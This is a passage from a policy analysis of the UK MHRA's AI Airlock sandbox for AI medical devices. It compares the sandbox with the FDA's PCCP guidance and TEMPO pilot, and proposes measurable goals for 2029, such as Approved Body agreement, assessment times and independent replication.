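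The Airlock avoids much of this confusion because one UK agency is responsible for both the sandbox and device law. It should therefore be able to turn findings into guidance faster than the EU can, which makes the lack of such guidance after two rounds more disappointing.

The US has gone further than the UK on device updates without first running a sandbox. In December 2022, Congress gave a legal basis to PCCPs, which are plans for updates that a regulator approves in advance. The US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), finalised its guidance on PCCPs for AI devices in December 2024. The UK's PCCP provisions were still in draft two years later.

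The US system shows that a regulator can introduce PCCPs without first running an Airlock, but not that the FDA set the right limits. Phase 3's theme gives the Airlock an opportunity to improve on the FDA's guidance by finding out which thresholds and monitoring methods work. The MHRA could save time by starting from that guidance and testing the parts that cause trouble for LLM products.

In December 2025 the FDA announced its own early-access pilot, TEMPO, for digital health devices. The agency may choose not to enforce some requirements for selected products while their makers collect data from patients. Such a programme could provide the evidence on outcomes that the Airlock lacks, but patients would bear more of the risk.

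### Measures for 2029

By the time the £3.6 million runs out, the following results would provide much better evidence than another satisfaction survey.

| Measure | Position in 2026 | A good result by March 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Action on recommendations | 13 Phase 2 recommendations addressed to the MHRA, with no deadlines | The MHRA has carried out each one or explained why not |
| Agreement between Approved Bodies on the same sample products | No published figure | More agreement after new guidance than before it |
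| Time taken to assess AI devices and their updates | No published figure | Shorter times without more serious incidents |
| What happened to each Airlock product | No public record | A yearly note on its class, certificates, incidents and any withdrawal |
| Independent checks | Candidates analysed their own Phase 2 tests | Someone else has reproduced the main result of each Phase 3 test |
| Errors that remain after clinicians' review | Neither round measured them over time | Several products with at least six months of data |

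Candidates would have to agree to some of this before they joined. The appliedAI Institute, a German research organisation, recommended that EU sandboxes use a standard template for their final reports and admit only companies that agree to let key findings be published. The MHRA could adopt both ideas at little cost, and also require candidates to commit to reporting on their product for two years after the tests.

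In 2029, the MHRA could also ask again whether the current framework is sufficient, as the Commission's call for evidence did. Less dissatisfaction would be encouraging only if the MHRA asked a similar mix of people, and it could not by itself show that the Airlock was responsible.

The two measures involving Approved Bodies are the most urgent because they need figures from before the rules change. Manufacturers and assessors may start following the MHRA's promised guidance on updates while it is still a draft. The agency could get a fair baseline by giving several Approved Bodies the same ten sample updates now and asking which ones need a new assessment. It could then repeat the test a year after the final guidance comes out.
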